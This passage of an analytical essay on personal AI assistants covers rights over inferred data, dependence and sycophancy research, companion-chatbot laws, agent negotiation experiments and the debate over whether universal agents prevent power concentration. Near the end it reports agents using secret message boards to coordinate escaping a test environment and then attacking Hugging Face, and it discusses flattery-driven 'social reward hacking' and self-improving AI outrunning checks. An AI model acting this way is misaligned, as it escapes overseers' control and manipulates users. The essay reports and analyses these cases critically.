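European law gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds about them, correct mistakes and, in many cases, have the data erased. Britain has kept similar rights, so Ruth has them too. Zaman and Garimella cite the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who argue that these rights protect the data people hand over but hardly protect what companies infer from it.

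Users probably have a right to see what an assistant has inferred about them, at least on paper, because inferences about an identifiable person can count as personal data. People in Dash and colleagues' study obtained their ChatGPT memories by asking for them. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that information can qualify for extra protection if it indirectly reveals a sensitive fact. The case concerned officials who had to publish their partners' names, which could reveal the officials' sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a record of monthly payments to a church could qualify because it reveals the payer's religion. The ruling does not bind British courts.

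Other rights are weaker. The European right to take data to another provider covers what a person supplied but, according to regulators' guidance, not what the company inferred from it. The right to correct data works for facts but not for judgements. Ruth can prove that she is not a young man, but she would struggle to prove that "relaxed about alcohol" is wrong, especially if she recently ordered wine. California's privacy law expressly counts inferences that a business uses to build a profile as personal information, and the state's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that residents can generally ask to see them.

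All these rights apply to organisations that hold records, so they give Ruth no claim against a colleague who reads her assistant's email about the office dinner and draws a conclusion.

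## Do people become dependent on an assistant that fits them?

A detailed profile can harm Ruth even if nobody else sees it, because she may come to depend on the assistant that uses it. She might hand over judgements she used to make herself, such as whether to forgive her manager, or lose a skill, such as planning a budget. She might also become attached to the assistant as if it were a person, and feel low when she can't talk to it. These problems can occur separately. For example, an accountant can rely on tax software without feeling any affection for it, and a lonely person can adore a chatbot but ignore its advice.

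### Relying on the assistant's judgement

Relying on good advice is usually sensible. Suppose a wrong recommendation costs Ruth £20 on average, and checking one takes £1 worth of her time. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, each unchecked recommendation costs her an expected £2, so she should check. If a better profile cuts the error rate to 2%, the expected cost falls to 40p, which is less than the £1 check, so she should stop checking.

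She is harmed when she misjudges the error rate. A close fit makes this mistake easy, because she can see at once that a reply suits her style and takes account of her tithe, but not whether the advice is sound. If she thinks the rate is 2% when it is 10%, she will stop checking and lose £200.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer a test that covers more than money. They say an assistant disempowers people to the extent that it leaves them with false beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically their own, or actions that don't match their values. Ordinary deference to an assistant can pass this test. Ruth's deference would fail if she sent her sister a message the assistant had written and later felt it didn't express what she meant.

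The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk was a distorted view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and apparently sent the assistant's messages word for word.

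These figures mostly measure risk, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. The team found signs that users had actually acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. That is probably an underestimate, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret what they did. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the risky ones got more approval than average, so training on ratings could make the problem worse. The study did not compare personalised and unpersonalised assistants.

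Two experiments made that comparison, and neither found that personalisation increased harmful reliance. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants who had received five days of relationship advice to find new uses for a household object with help from an AI, some of whose suggestions were impossible. People with a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants. Those whose model had memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but accepting a good suggestion is not over-reliance. In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that tailoring explanations to people's jobs or hobbies did not detectably change how often they abandoned the experts' recommendation. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI followed the assistant more often, even though they trusted its competence less.

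Agreeableness has a clearer effect. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with its users or flatters them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI were about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again.

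Cheng and colleagues varied agreement but not personalisation. An assistant could easily combine the two, because a user's profile is evidence of what they would like to hear. An assistant with access to Ruth's history could take her side against her manager in the terms she finds most convincing.

### Losing skills

Losing a skill does not always leave a person worse off. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. Ruth could similarly forget how to compare energy tariffs without being harmed. Losing the ability to budget would be more serious if she needed it to notice the assistant's mistakes or to cope when the service was down, or if she valued being able to manage her own money.

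A close fit could speed up this loss or prevent it. An assistant with access to Ruth's accounts might finish her budget before she opened the spreadsheet, so she would never practise budgeting. But an assistant with a record of what she can already do could give her the smallest hint she needs.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how people perform after losing AI help. They gave 354 Americans 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. On the last three, they solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

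Part of that gap may come from how the researchers chose which participants to include. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 667 people and tested everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

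The results of the repeat also depended on how people had used the AI:

| Group | Share of people with the AI | Solved without help | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | — | 77% | 7% |
| Mostly asked for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Had the AI but did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |

All four groups had done about equally well on the opening test. But people chose how to use the AI, so the table does not prove that asking for answers caused the damage.

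Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and everyone had the same unpersonalised AI. The experiments show a short-term harm from having help and then losing it, but they do not show how long the harm lasts or whether a personal profile would change it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because companies' records show which tasks people do with AI but not what they could do alone. Fan proposes linking usage records, with people's consent, to independent tests, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

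### Becoming attached

People grow fond of many things that cannot love them back, such as a car or a character in a novel, and this is usually harmless. Addiction research offers a better sign of trouble than fondness, because it distinguishes wanting something from liking it. If Ruth feels a growing need to talk to her assistant but enjoys the conversations less and gets no benefit from them, the attachment is probably bad for her. The attachment is also harmful if it crowds out her friends.

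A personalised assistant might ask how Tuesday's meeting went, as a friend would. In their 2024 taxonomy, Kirk and colleagues expected personalisation to encourage attachment, because more empathetic conversations would lead people to treat the model as human and confide in it more.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, is the best-known trial on the subject, but it did not test whether people become dependent on an assistant that fits them. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or self-chosen topics. People who used it more each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. These are correlations, since participants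 chose how much to use it, and a bad month could easily make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

The assigned conditions had small, mixed effects. People who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points higher on a four-point loneliness scale than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points lower on a five-point dependence scale. Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users at the same level of use, though this advantage faded among heavy users.

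Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied both an AI model's warmth and its memory in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed experiences of their own. Half the participants had a model with memory of earlier conversations.

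Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised people's sadness at the end of each week's conversations by 6.0 points out of 100 and their interest in future AI companionship by 5.8. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points by the twentieth session. They did not measurably improve emotional or social health. About 23% of all participants showed the worrying pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

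Memory had a much smaller effect than warmth. People clearly noticed it, but it had no detectable effect on how much they liked the model or on their wellbeing. It moved their view of the AI 3.0 points from "tool" towards "friend", compared with 14.5 points for warmth. It also made AI in general seem 4.5 points more conscious.

One reason may be that warmth makes people feel known when they aren't. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm version were 13.2 points more inclined to think it remembered them. Akbulut and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their participants felt closer to the model with each session, whether or not it had any information about them.

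So on present evidence, an assistant's manner affects attachment more than its profile of the user does. But neither trial resembles a year with an agent that reads Ruth's email and manages her evenings. The models in these trials had only a questionnaire or summaries of a few short chats.

### Effects on other relationships

Attachment to an assistant matters more if it harms people's relationships with each other. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or to have no AI. None of the models had memory of earlier conversations.

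People who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The researchers' analysis suggests that this smaller gap partly explains their lower satisfaction. If so, a warm and agreeable assistant could make Ruth less satisfied with the time she spends with friends, even if it never discouraged her from seeing them.

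Personalisation might even reduce one of these side effects. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people became less comfortable asking friends or experts for advice after five days with an unpersonalised model or one with memory, but not after five days with one that used a survey profile. The researchers suggest that a model that draws on survey answers seems more like a machine and is less likely to take a friend's place. This is a guess about a single result, but it is a reason not to treat every kind of personalisation as the same.

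### Companionship and independence

There is a serious case for welcoming some dependence. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. A housebound person may have only a chatbot to talk to at midnight.

The longer trials are less encouraging but inconclusive. Loneliness fell slightly during Fang and colleagues' trial, but every participant used a chatbot, so the season could explain the fall. Kirk and colleagues found no average benefit over four weeks in a sample chosen to resemble the British population, but the few people who are badly isolated could still have benefited.

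For people with disabilities, relying on an assistant can increase independence. A blind man who uses one to read his post depends on it completely, but no longer has to show his bank statements to a neighbour. A close fit helps him because the assistant can learn which letters he wants read in full. It would make little sense to count his reliance as harm or to nag him to manage alone. His main risk is that the provider might raise the price or withdraw the service.

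### Delegating family life

Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, has a different objection to agents in the home. She thinks they lead people to "delegate things that other people savor", according to *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Responding to the agent that helps Mark Zuckerberg and his daughter bake, she asked what the AI was doing that a loving father couldn't do or wouldn't want to do. She also pointed out that most parents are struggling to find more time with their children.

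One reply is that Zuckerberg still does the baking, and a parent with a free hour on Saturday might bake more often if the shopping were already done. That would give parents more of the time Turkle wants for them.

The reply works well for shopping but less well for choosing a recipe together or rescuing a collapsed cake, which can be much of the fun. An agent that offers suggestions throughout does some of this for the family. Families will disagree about which tasks are chores, so each should be able to decide for itself. But when an agent offers to do everything, a family can easily hand over the parts it enjoys without deciding to.

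### Socioaffective alignment

In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) propose judging an assistant by the relationship it forms with its user over time as well as by its individual replies. They start from the idea that user and assistant influence each other. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues such as flattery to win high ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing.

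The proposal draws on a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and close relationships. These needs closely match the three kinds of dependence. An assistant that met the standard would leave Ruth able to do what she cares about doing, let her reach her own judgements, and support her friendships.

This gives designers a better target than satisfaction, but it is a research agenda and has not been tested as a method. It also leaves designers with hard choices when the needs conflict. After a bad day, Ruth may sincerely prefer the assistant's company to her friends', and overriding that preference to protect her relationships would take away some of her autonomy.

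### Design measures and their tests

Limiting human-like behaviour has the best evidence behind it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the cold versions as helpful as the warm ones and liked them more as the weeks passed. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level. However, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version at the end felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

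Cheng and colleagues compared friendly and machine-like wording in a separate experiment, and sycophantic replies distorted people's judgement about equally in both styles. To protect Ruth's judgement, designers would therefore have to change how readily the assistant agrees with her, because a cooler tone would not fix bad advice. Users may resist this change. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their AIs without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

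Prompting people to decide for themselves also reduces overreliance, with a similar drawback. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. With these designs, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI showed its suggestion and reasons straight away, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on skills in which practising maths with GPT-4 left high-school students worse at working alone. A version designed as a tutor partly prevented this.

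Personal alignment could make such measures easier to accept, because Ruth could choose them to suit her own values. In a calm moment, she might tell the assistant to ask for her own view first on family matters, but to keep handling energy tariffs without asking. Nobody appears to have tested whether people leave such settings on.

The evidence for reminders is weaker. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a sycophantic reply came from an AI and told others that it came from a person. The reply affected both groups' judgement about equally. The experiment did not measure attachment or test reminders to take a break.

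### Rules on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have nevertheless relied heavily on reminders. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

California's law followed in January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might take it for a human, and to publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also take steps to keep the chatbot from showing the user sexually explicit images, and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. In Europe, the AI Act has required providers since August 2026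 to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

The American laws may not cover an assistant like Ruth's. New York's law defines a companion as a system that remembers users to personalise conversations, asks them unprompted questions about their emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A personal agent could easily do all three, but the law would not cover one that never asked about emotions unprompted. California's law exempts chatbots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it is less clear whether a general personal agent is covered.

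Osmonbekov reports that in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission began examining what seven companies, including Meta, were doing to protect children who use companion chatbots. Meta later added parental controls and, in January 2026, paused teenagers' access to its AI characters.

None of these rules limits how attached an adult may become. The three-hour interval between reminders is also very long compared with ordinary use. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so even that person would rarely, if ever, have seen a second reminder.

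## Would a personal AI for everyone keep power from concentrating?

Steering, leaks and dependence mainly threaten the person who uses an assistant. For society as a whole, some supporters of personal AI expect that if everyone has a loyal agent, no person, company, government or AI system will be able to dominate the rest.

### The balance-of-power argument

Mark Zuckerberg sets out this case in Meta's August 2026 essay. It runs roughly as follows:

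1. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone.
2. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, as long as none of them is much stronger than the rest.
3. Giving everyone a superintelligent agent would create such a balance and tilt it towards individuals.
4. People won't adopt agents they don't trust. So once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, companies will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests.
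5. The same balance would keep humanity in control of AI, because rival agents would check one another too.

Zuckerberg supports the third step with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everybody had one, he thinks, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford much better lawyers. Similarly, he thinks one person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would find and fix the weaknesses.

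The first step is plausible, since even Yampolskiy's three voters could not settle what a shared AI should protect first. But it does not rule out a shared AI, which could in principle enforce a limited set of rules that most people accept and let them decide the rest for themselves, as decent legal systems do.

The second step relies on a strong state, which the thought experiment takes for granted. Suppose Ruth sues the company that owns her damp flat, and both sides have superintelligent lawyers. A judge still has to decide the case, and the state has to make the landlord pay. The two sides balance each other partly because both answer to a state far stronger than either of them.

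### Agents for companies and states

The landlord may also have a much better AI lawyer than Ruth does. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, finds it strange to hope that individuals will get loyal agents while companies and governments won't. Gradual disempowerment is the prospect that people slowly lose influence over society as AI replaces them in the roles that gave them influence.

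Kulveit illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Individuals start with 60% of the influence in the world, companies with 20% and states with 20%. Suppose that personal agents double the influence of individuals, while AI multiplies the influence of companies and states by 10. The individuals' share is then

60 × 2 / (60 × 2 + 20 × 10 + 20 × 10) = 120 / 520 ≈ 23%

Individuals can do twice as much as before, but their share of the total has fallen from a majority to less than a quarter. In this example, they lose their majority once AI helps institutions more than 1.5 times as much as it helps individuals.

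The multipliers of 2 and 10 are guesses, and influence is not really a single quantity. Individuals also own companies and elect governments, so they could share some of the institutions' gains. But there are several reasons to expect institutions to gain more.

One is money. Ruth might have a free AI agent, while the landlord pays for the best model and lets it work on the case for a week. Meta's planned auction for extra computing power would make this easy. Rich companies already hire better lawyers, but Kulveit thinks AI would widen the gap. At present a company relies on people to do its thinking, and Ruth might outwit the person it assigns to her case. She is unlikely to outwit a far more powerful AI, even with a cheap one helping her.

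Large organisations also waste much of their intelligence because information gets lost between departments and decisions wait for meetings. AI could remove many of these obstacles, but individuals wouldn't gain in this way because they have no departments to connect.

Coordination would be a problem even if every agent were equally capable. A landlord with a thousand flats could run a thousand agents that share information and pursue one goal. The tenants' agents would serve a thousand different people, some wanting lower rents, some wanting repairs, and a few hoping to buy. The easy bargaining that Krier imagines might help the tenants form a common front. Kulveit thinks this kind of coordination is worth developing ahead of other AI abilities.

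Zuckerberg's own proposals would strengthen the state. He wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models before the public gets the finished ones, and he thinks the people who keep criminals in check must always have more power and resources. This is sensible protection against crime, but it would make the state the best-equipped party, so individuals could not rely only on equal agents checking one another. They would also need courts and elections to restrain the state.

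People could lose influence at work too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Futurism, objected to Zuckerberg's 2025 memo, saying that business owners with a superintelligence will automate other people's jobs if they can. Workers whom employers don't need can't win anything by going on strike. Zuckerberg replies in the 2026 essay that computing power will always be limited, so using it for inventions will make more sense than using it to replace workers. Limited computing power protects a job only while the computing power needed to do that job costs more than the worker's wage.

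Kulveit still sees some value in personal agents. In the same example, if companies and states had AI and individuals had none, the individuals' share would fall to 60 / 460, or 13%. Personal agents raise that share by 10 percentage points, but it remains far below the original 60%. Kulveit thinks closing the rest of the gap requires something like a state aligned with giving its citizens more power.

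Kulveit also worries that economic remedies ignore where people's preferences come from. If companies with better AI can shape what Ruth wants, an agent that faithfully pursues her wishes will also serve the companies.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

Researchers can partly determine by experiment how much a stronger agent gains. Kulveit's group tried to study this by having AI systems negotiate, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. Other researchers have since run larger tests.

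Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent had $100 to spend, and the agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

The company ran four versions of this market side by side. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People actually exchanged goods based on the results of one all-Opus version, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

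For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The price gaps may be somewhat overstated, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

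The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

People could not make up for a weak agent by giving it tough instructions. Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price.

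However, a more capable model does not always get the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand for a product bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. Within one company's range, the stronger model did somewhat better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 37.9% of the gains from the deal, and the weaker GPT-5-mini kept 35.2%.

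The choice of provider mattered more than the model's general ability. When the best models from different companies negotiated with each other, Google's Gemini kept 48% of the gains as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen kept 27%. But the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best.

Liang and Xu's results are a reason to doubt that whoever has the cleverest AI will win every negotiation. They are less comforting for Ruth, because she would have to know which provider's agent suits which kind of deal. She may negotiate only two mortgages in her life, so she has less chance to learn this than a bank that negotiates thousands and can test models and settings until it finds the best ones.

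An agent's settings can matter a great deal. In Liang and Xu's game, most of the differences in how the two sides split the gains came from how patient the researchers had told each agent to be. Patience was a real bargaining advantage because both sides had information about how much the other would lose from delay. Sounding tough gives no such advantage, which may explain why aggressive instructions failed in Project Deal.

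Businesses that respond quickly may also gain at customers' expense. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of invented restaurants and contractors. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when search worked ideally, and they did much worse at larger scale. All the models were far too ready to accept the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

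Newer models may be less hasty. But any predictable habit in Ruth's agent would be valuable to a business that discovered it, because millions of other customers' agents would probably share it.

None of these experiments pitted an individual's free AI agent against a large company's best one in a negotiation over something important. They support the claim that unequal agents can produce unequal deals, but they can't show whether the multiplier for institutions would be 3 or 30.

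### Who controls the shared system

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decades in favour of decentralised AI, agrees with Zuckerberg's goal but not with how Meta would pursue it. In a response published on the same day as the essay and summarised by Shimabukuro, Goertzel argues that a balance of power among a system's users does not extend to control of the system itself. In his view, if every agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, an arrangement he calls "home ownership in a company town", people get access but Meta keeps the power.

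Suppose everyone in Ruth's town uses an agent from the same provider, and the town is debating whether to let that provider build a data centre. The agents are equally capable, so no resident has an unfair advantage over another. But the provider could use a single update to make all the agents slightly more favourable to data centres.

Even superintelligent agents would have struggled to help residents of Richland Parish, Louisiana, oppose Meta's data centre there, because the plan was secret. Zuckerberg presents the project as a model of how to work with local people, and says that extra tax revenue paid for $50,000 bonuses for teachers in the parish. But Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column by a writer whose fiancé works at Anthropic, cites a New York Times investigation which found that the deal involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements and that there was no public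 meeting before state officials announced it.

Ownership of computing power is already concentrated. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, points out that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's total. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that making AI more intelligent has required more computing power, data and electricity. Computers became smaller and more widely distributed after the 1970s, but AI is moving into ever larger data centres.

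Zuckerberg has partial answers. He wants several leading AI companies whose models have different values, so that no single provider's update could sway everyone. The new powers of Meta's independent directors limit his authority but not the company's.

The third and most far-reaching answer is to publish models' parameters so that people can run them without the company's permission, as Meta is doing with some of its models. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), these include Muse Glimmer and a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and they are the largest open models from an American company. Shimabukuro reports that Muse Glimmer is small enough for a personal computer. If Ruth ran her agent on it at home, a provider couldn't change the agent through updates, but the gap in ability between her agent and a company's would widen.

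### When attack is easier than defence

If a provider can't control an agent, it also can't stop the agent when someone uses it to do harm. Mark Zuckerberg discusses both hacking and bioterrorism in his essay, so 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* is unfair when it complains that he never considers that some people might not use their agents for good. But his answer depends on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do.

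In cybersecurity, giving everyone AI may well favor defenders in the long run. Once somebody finds a weakness and fixes it, everyone who installs the fix is safe from that attack. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, he wants AI companies to help the government strengthen critical systems before the public gets new models. That precaution makes sense only if releasing a model to everyone at once could give attackers a head start.

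Biology is harder, because nobody can send the whole population a fix overnight. Suppose 3 billion people have agents that could help design a dangerous virus, and one person in 100 million would use an agent for that. There would be 30 attackers. If the authorities had a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all of them would be

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

There would therefore be about a one in four chance that at least one attack succeeded. If one person in 10 million were willing to try, there would be 300 attackers, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 5%. The other users' good intentions would help only if their agents improved the defences, for example by detecting a new disease early or speeding up work on a vaccine.

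A courtroom is different because the lawyers on each side answer each other, and a court can correct a mistake on appeal. Ruth's agent can't counteract a virus that someone else has released.

Zuckerberg argues that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would restrict dangerous materials rather than knowledge, speed up approval of new treatments, and adjust the strategy if cases of harm start to appear. That record is somewhat reassuring, but attackers in the past usually needed expertise that a superintelligent agent would supply. Platformer objects that he does not explain how to handle a harm that leaves no chance to adjust, such as an engineered pandemic.

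A provider could train its agents to refuse such requests, and Zuckerberg accepts that some safety boundaries are necessary. But these limits would have to work for billions of users, and people can often remove them from models whose parameters are public. Relying on refusals would also make safety depend on the companies or governments that set the limits, not just on a balance among users.

### What billions of users would prove

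In the fourth step, Zuckerberg makes his most unusual claim, that mass adoption of agents would show that companies had solved alignment. He reasons that billions of people will adopt agents only if the agents serve their interests.

The conclusion follows if people would refuse agents that don't serve them. But users can miss disloyalty, as most readers did in the book experiment, and the people using Haiku did not notice that they got worse prices. An agent only has to seem loyal to be adopted, which is easier to achieve than actual loyalty.

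A calculation with invented numbers shows how little adoption might prove. Suppose half of all possible agents are truly loyal. A loyal agent has a 90% chance of becoming popular, and a subtly disloyal one has a 60% chance, because most people can't tell the difference. The probability that a popular agent is loyal is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

An agent's popularity raises the probability that it is loyal only from 50% to 60%. Popularity would be better evidence if independent auditors could look inside the agents and publish what they found, because disloyal agents would then be less likely to become popular.

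Users also have little reason to object when an agent harms somebody else. A landlord might be delighted with an agent that quietly left immigrants off his list of possible tenants. Even a billion satisfied users would therefore not be evidence that an agent treats other people fairly.

According to Yank-Jacobs, Zuckerberg argued in September 2026 that markets give AI companies enough incentive to keep their products under control. But while customers can punish a company whose agent loses their money, they have less reason to leave over a small risk of a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

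### Control over AI itself

Platformer mainly criticizes Zuckerberg for treating AI safety as a question of who has the technology, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control it. If developers can't control their systems, giving everyone an AI could spread the danger.

Zuckerberg thinks that the risk of losing control of AI would be limited because many agents with different goals would restrain one another, much as competing businesses do. This might work if agents reliably obeyed their own users, with only occasional failures. But millions of agents may be copies of the same model, so a single flaw could affect all of them at once, and rivalry between their users would then offer little protection.

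Agents might also cooperate when their developers want them contained. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their hacking out of a test environment, and built new ones after the company found and deleted the first. An agent that was supposed to be isolated later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zuckerberg cites the attack as evidence for his side, because Hugging Face used widely available open models to repair the weaknesses. Open models did help with the defence, but the attack began with a failure to contain an agent, which wider distribution would not have prevented.

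Those agents all belonged to one company, and agents that serve rival users may have less reason to work together. Nobody has tested this with billions of agents.

Zuckerberg also describes how the balance could fail. A self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. If it ran on 1% of the world's computing power, its effective power would be 100 (1 × 100), compared with 99 for everybody else combined.

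He suggests two ways to avoid this. Several companies might develop self-improving AI at about the same time, so that their systems check one another, although he sees no clear reason to expect those systems to be benevolent. Alternatively, companies committed to individual empowerment could build enough data centres to compete while devoting the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals.

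The same calculation shows why directing most of the world's computing power might not be enough. In the example, people direct 99% of it and are still weaker than the self-improving system. They would keep up only if they got its efficiency gains quickly. Zuckerberg says that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, which would help if the system took years to pull ahead, but not much if it took only weeks.

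### Releasing AI in small steps

A plan from August 2026 aims to keep power from concentrating by improving AI assistants in small steps. Everyone would first get an assistant that is clever but not superintelligent. Developers would then make the next version only slightly better, so that whoever had it could not defeat everyone with the old version combined. They would give the new version to everyone and repeat the process.

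Zuckerberg's argument depends on whoever builds a superintelligence choosing to share it. The plan addresses this gap by making each new version only a small step beyond the last. A developer that kept a new version for itself would then risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win. For this to hold in the earlier example, where a system has 1% of the world's computing power, its efficiency advantage would have to stay well below 99-fold.

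The plan's author gives it perhaps a 1–10% chance of working and would prefer an international agreement to pause AI development. Even the gradual version would need a binding treaty, monitoring of computer chips and a way to shut down data centres that broke the rules. Preventing AI from concentrating power would therefore require giving some authority great power over AI. The author also doubts that small steps would help with weapons that are easier to use than to stop.

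Even a successful balance of power would leave out anyone who can't direct an AI agent, such as factory-farmed chickens and people who haven't been born yet. They would depend on the goodwill of people who have agents.

### The case for concentrated control

Some people who worry about AI risk think that distributing superintelligence widely could be worse than letting one person or a small group control it. They argue that earlier balances of power lasted because rulers needed their subjects' labour and nobody could invent decisive new weapons at will. With superintelligent AI, whoever attacked first might win, so rivalry would favour the most ruthless. Preventing such attacks might require watching everyone who could build a weapon, which would concentrate power in the hands of the watchers.

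A more optimistic version of the argument adds that power would improve most people's character over time. On this view, past rulers did much of their harm because they feared rivals, competed for wealth or believed flatterers. A ruler with total security, nearly unlimited wealth and a loyal, truthful AI would have none of these problems and could be generous while giving up almost nothing. One supporter puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

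The warning about rivalry is more convincing than the forecast about rulers. Nobody has held power that was both absolute and secure, so there are no cases to learn from. The people who fight hardest to get such power may also be worse than average. The forecast assumes that the AI is loyal and truthful, which developers can't yet guarantee. The same supporter also concedes a 1–10% chance of a very bad outcome, which the rest of humanity could not reverse.

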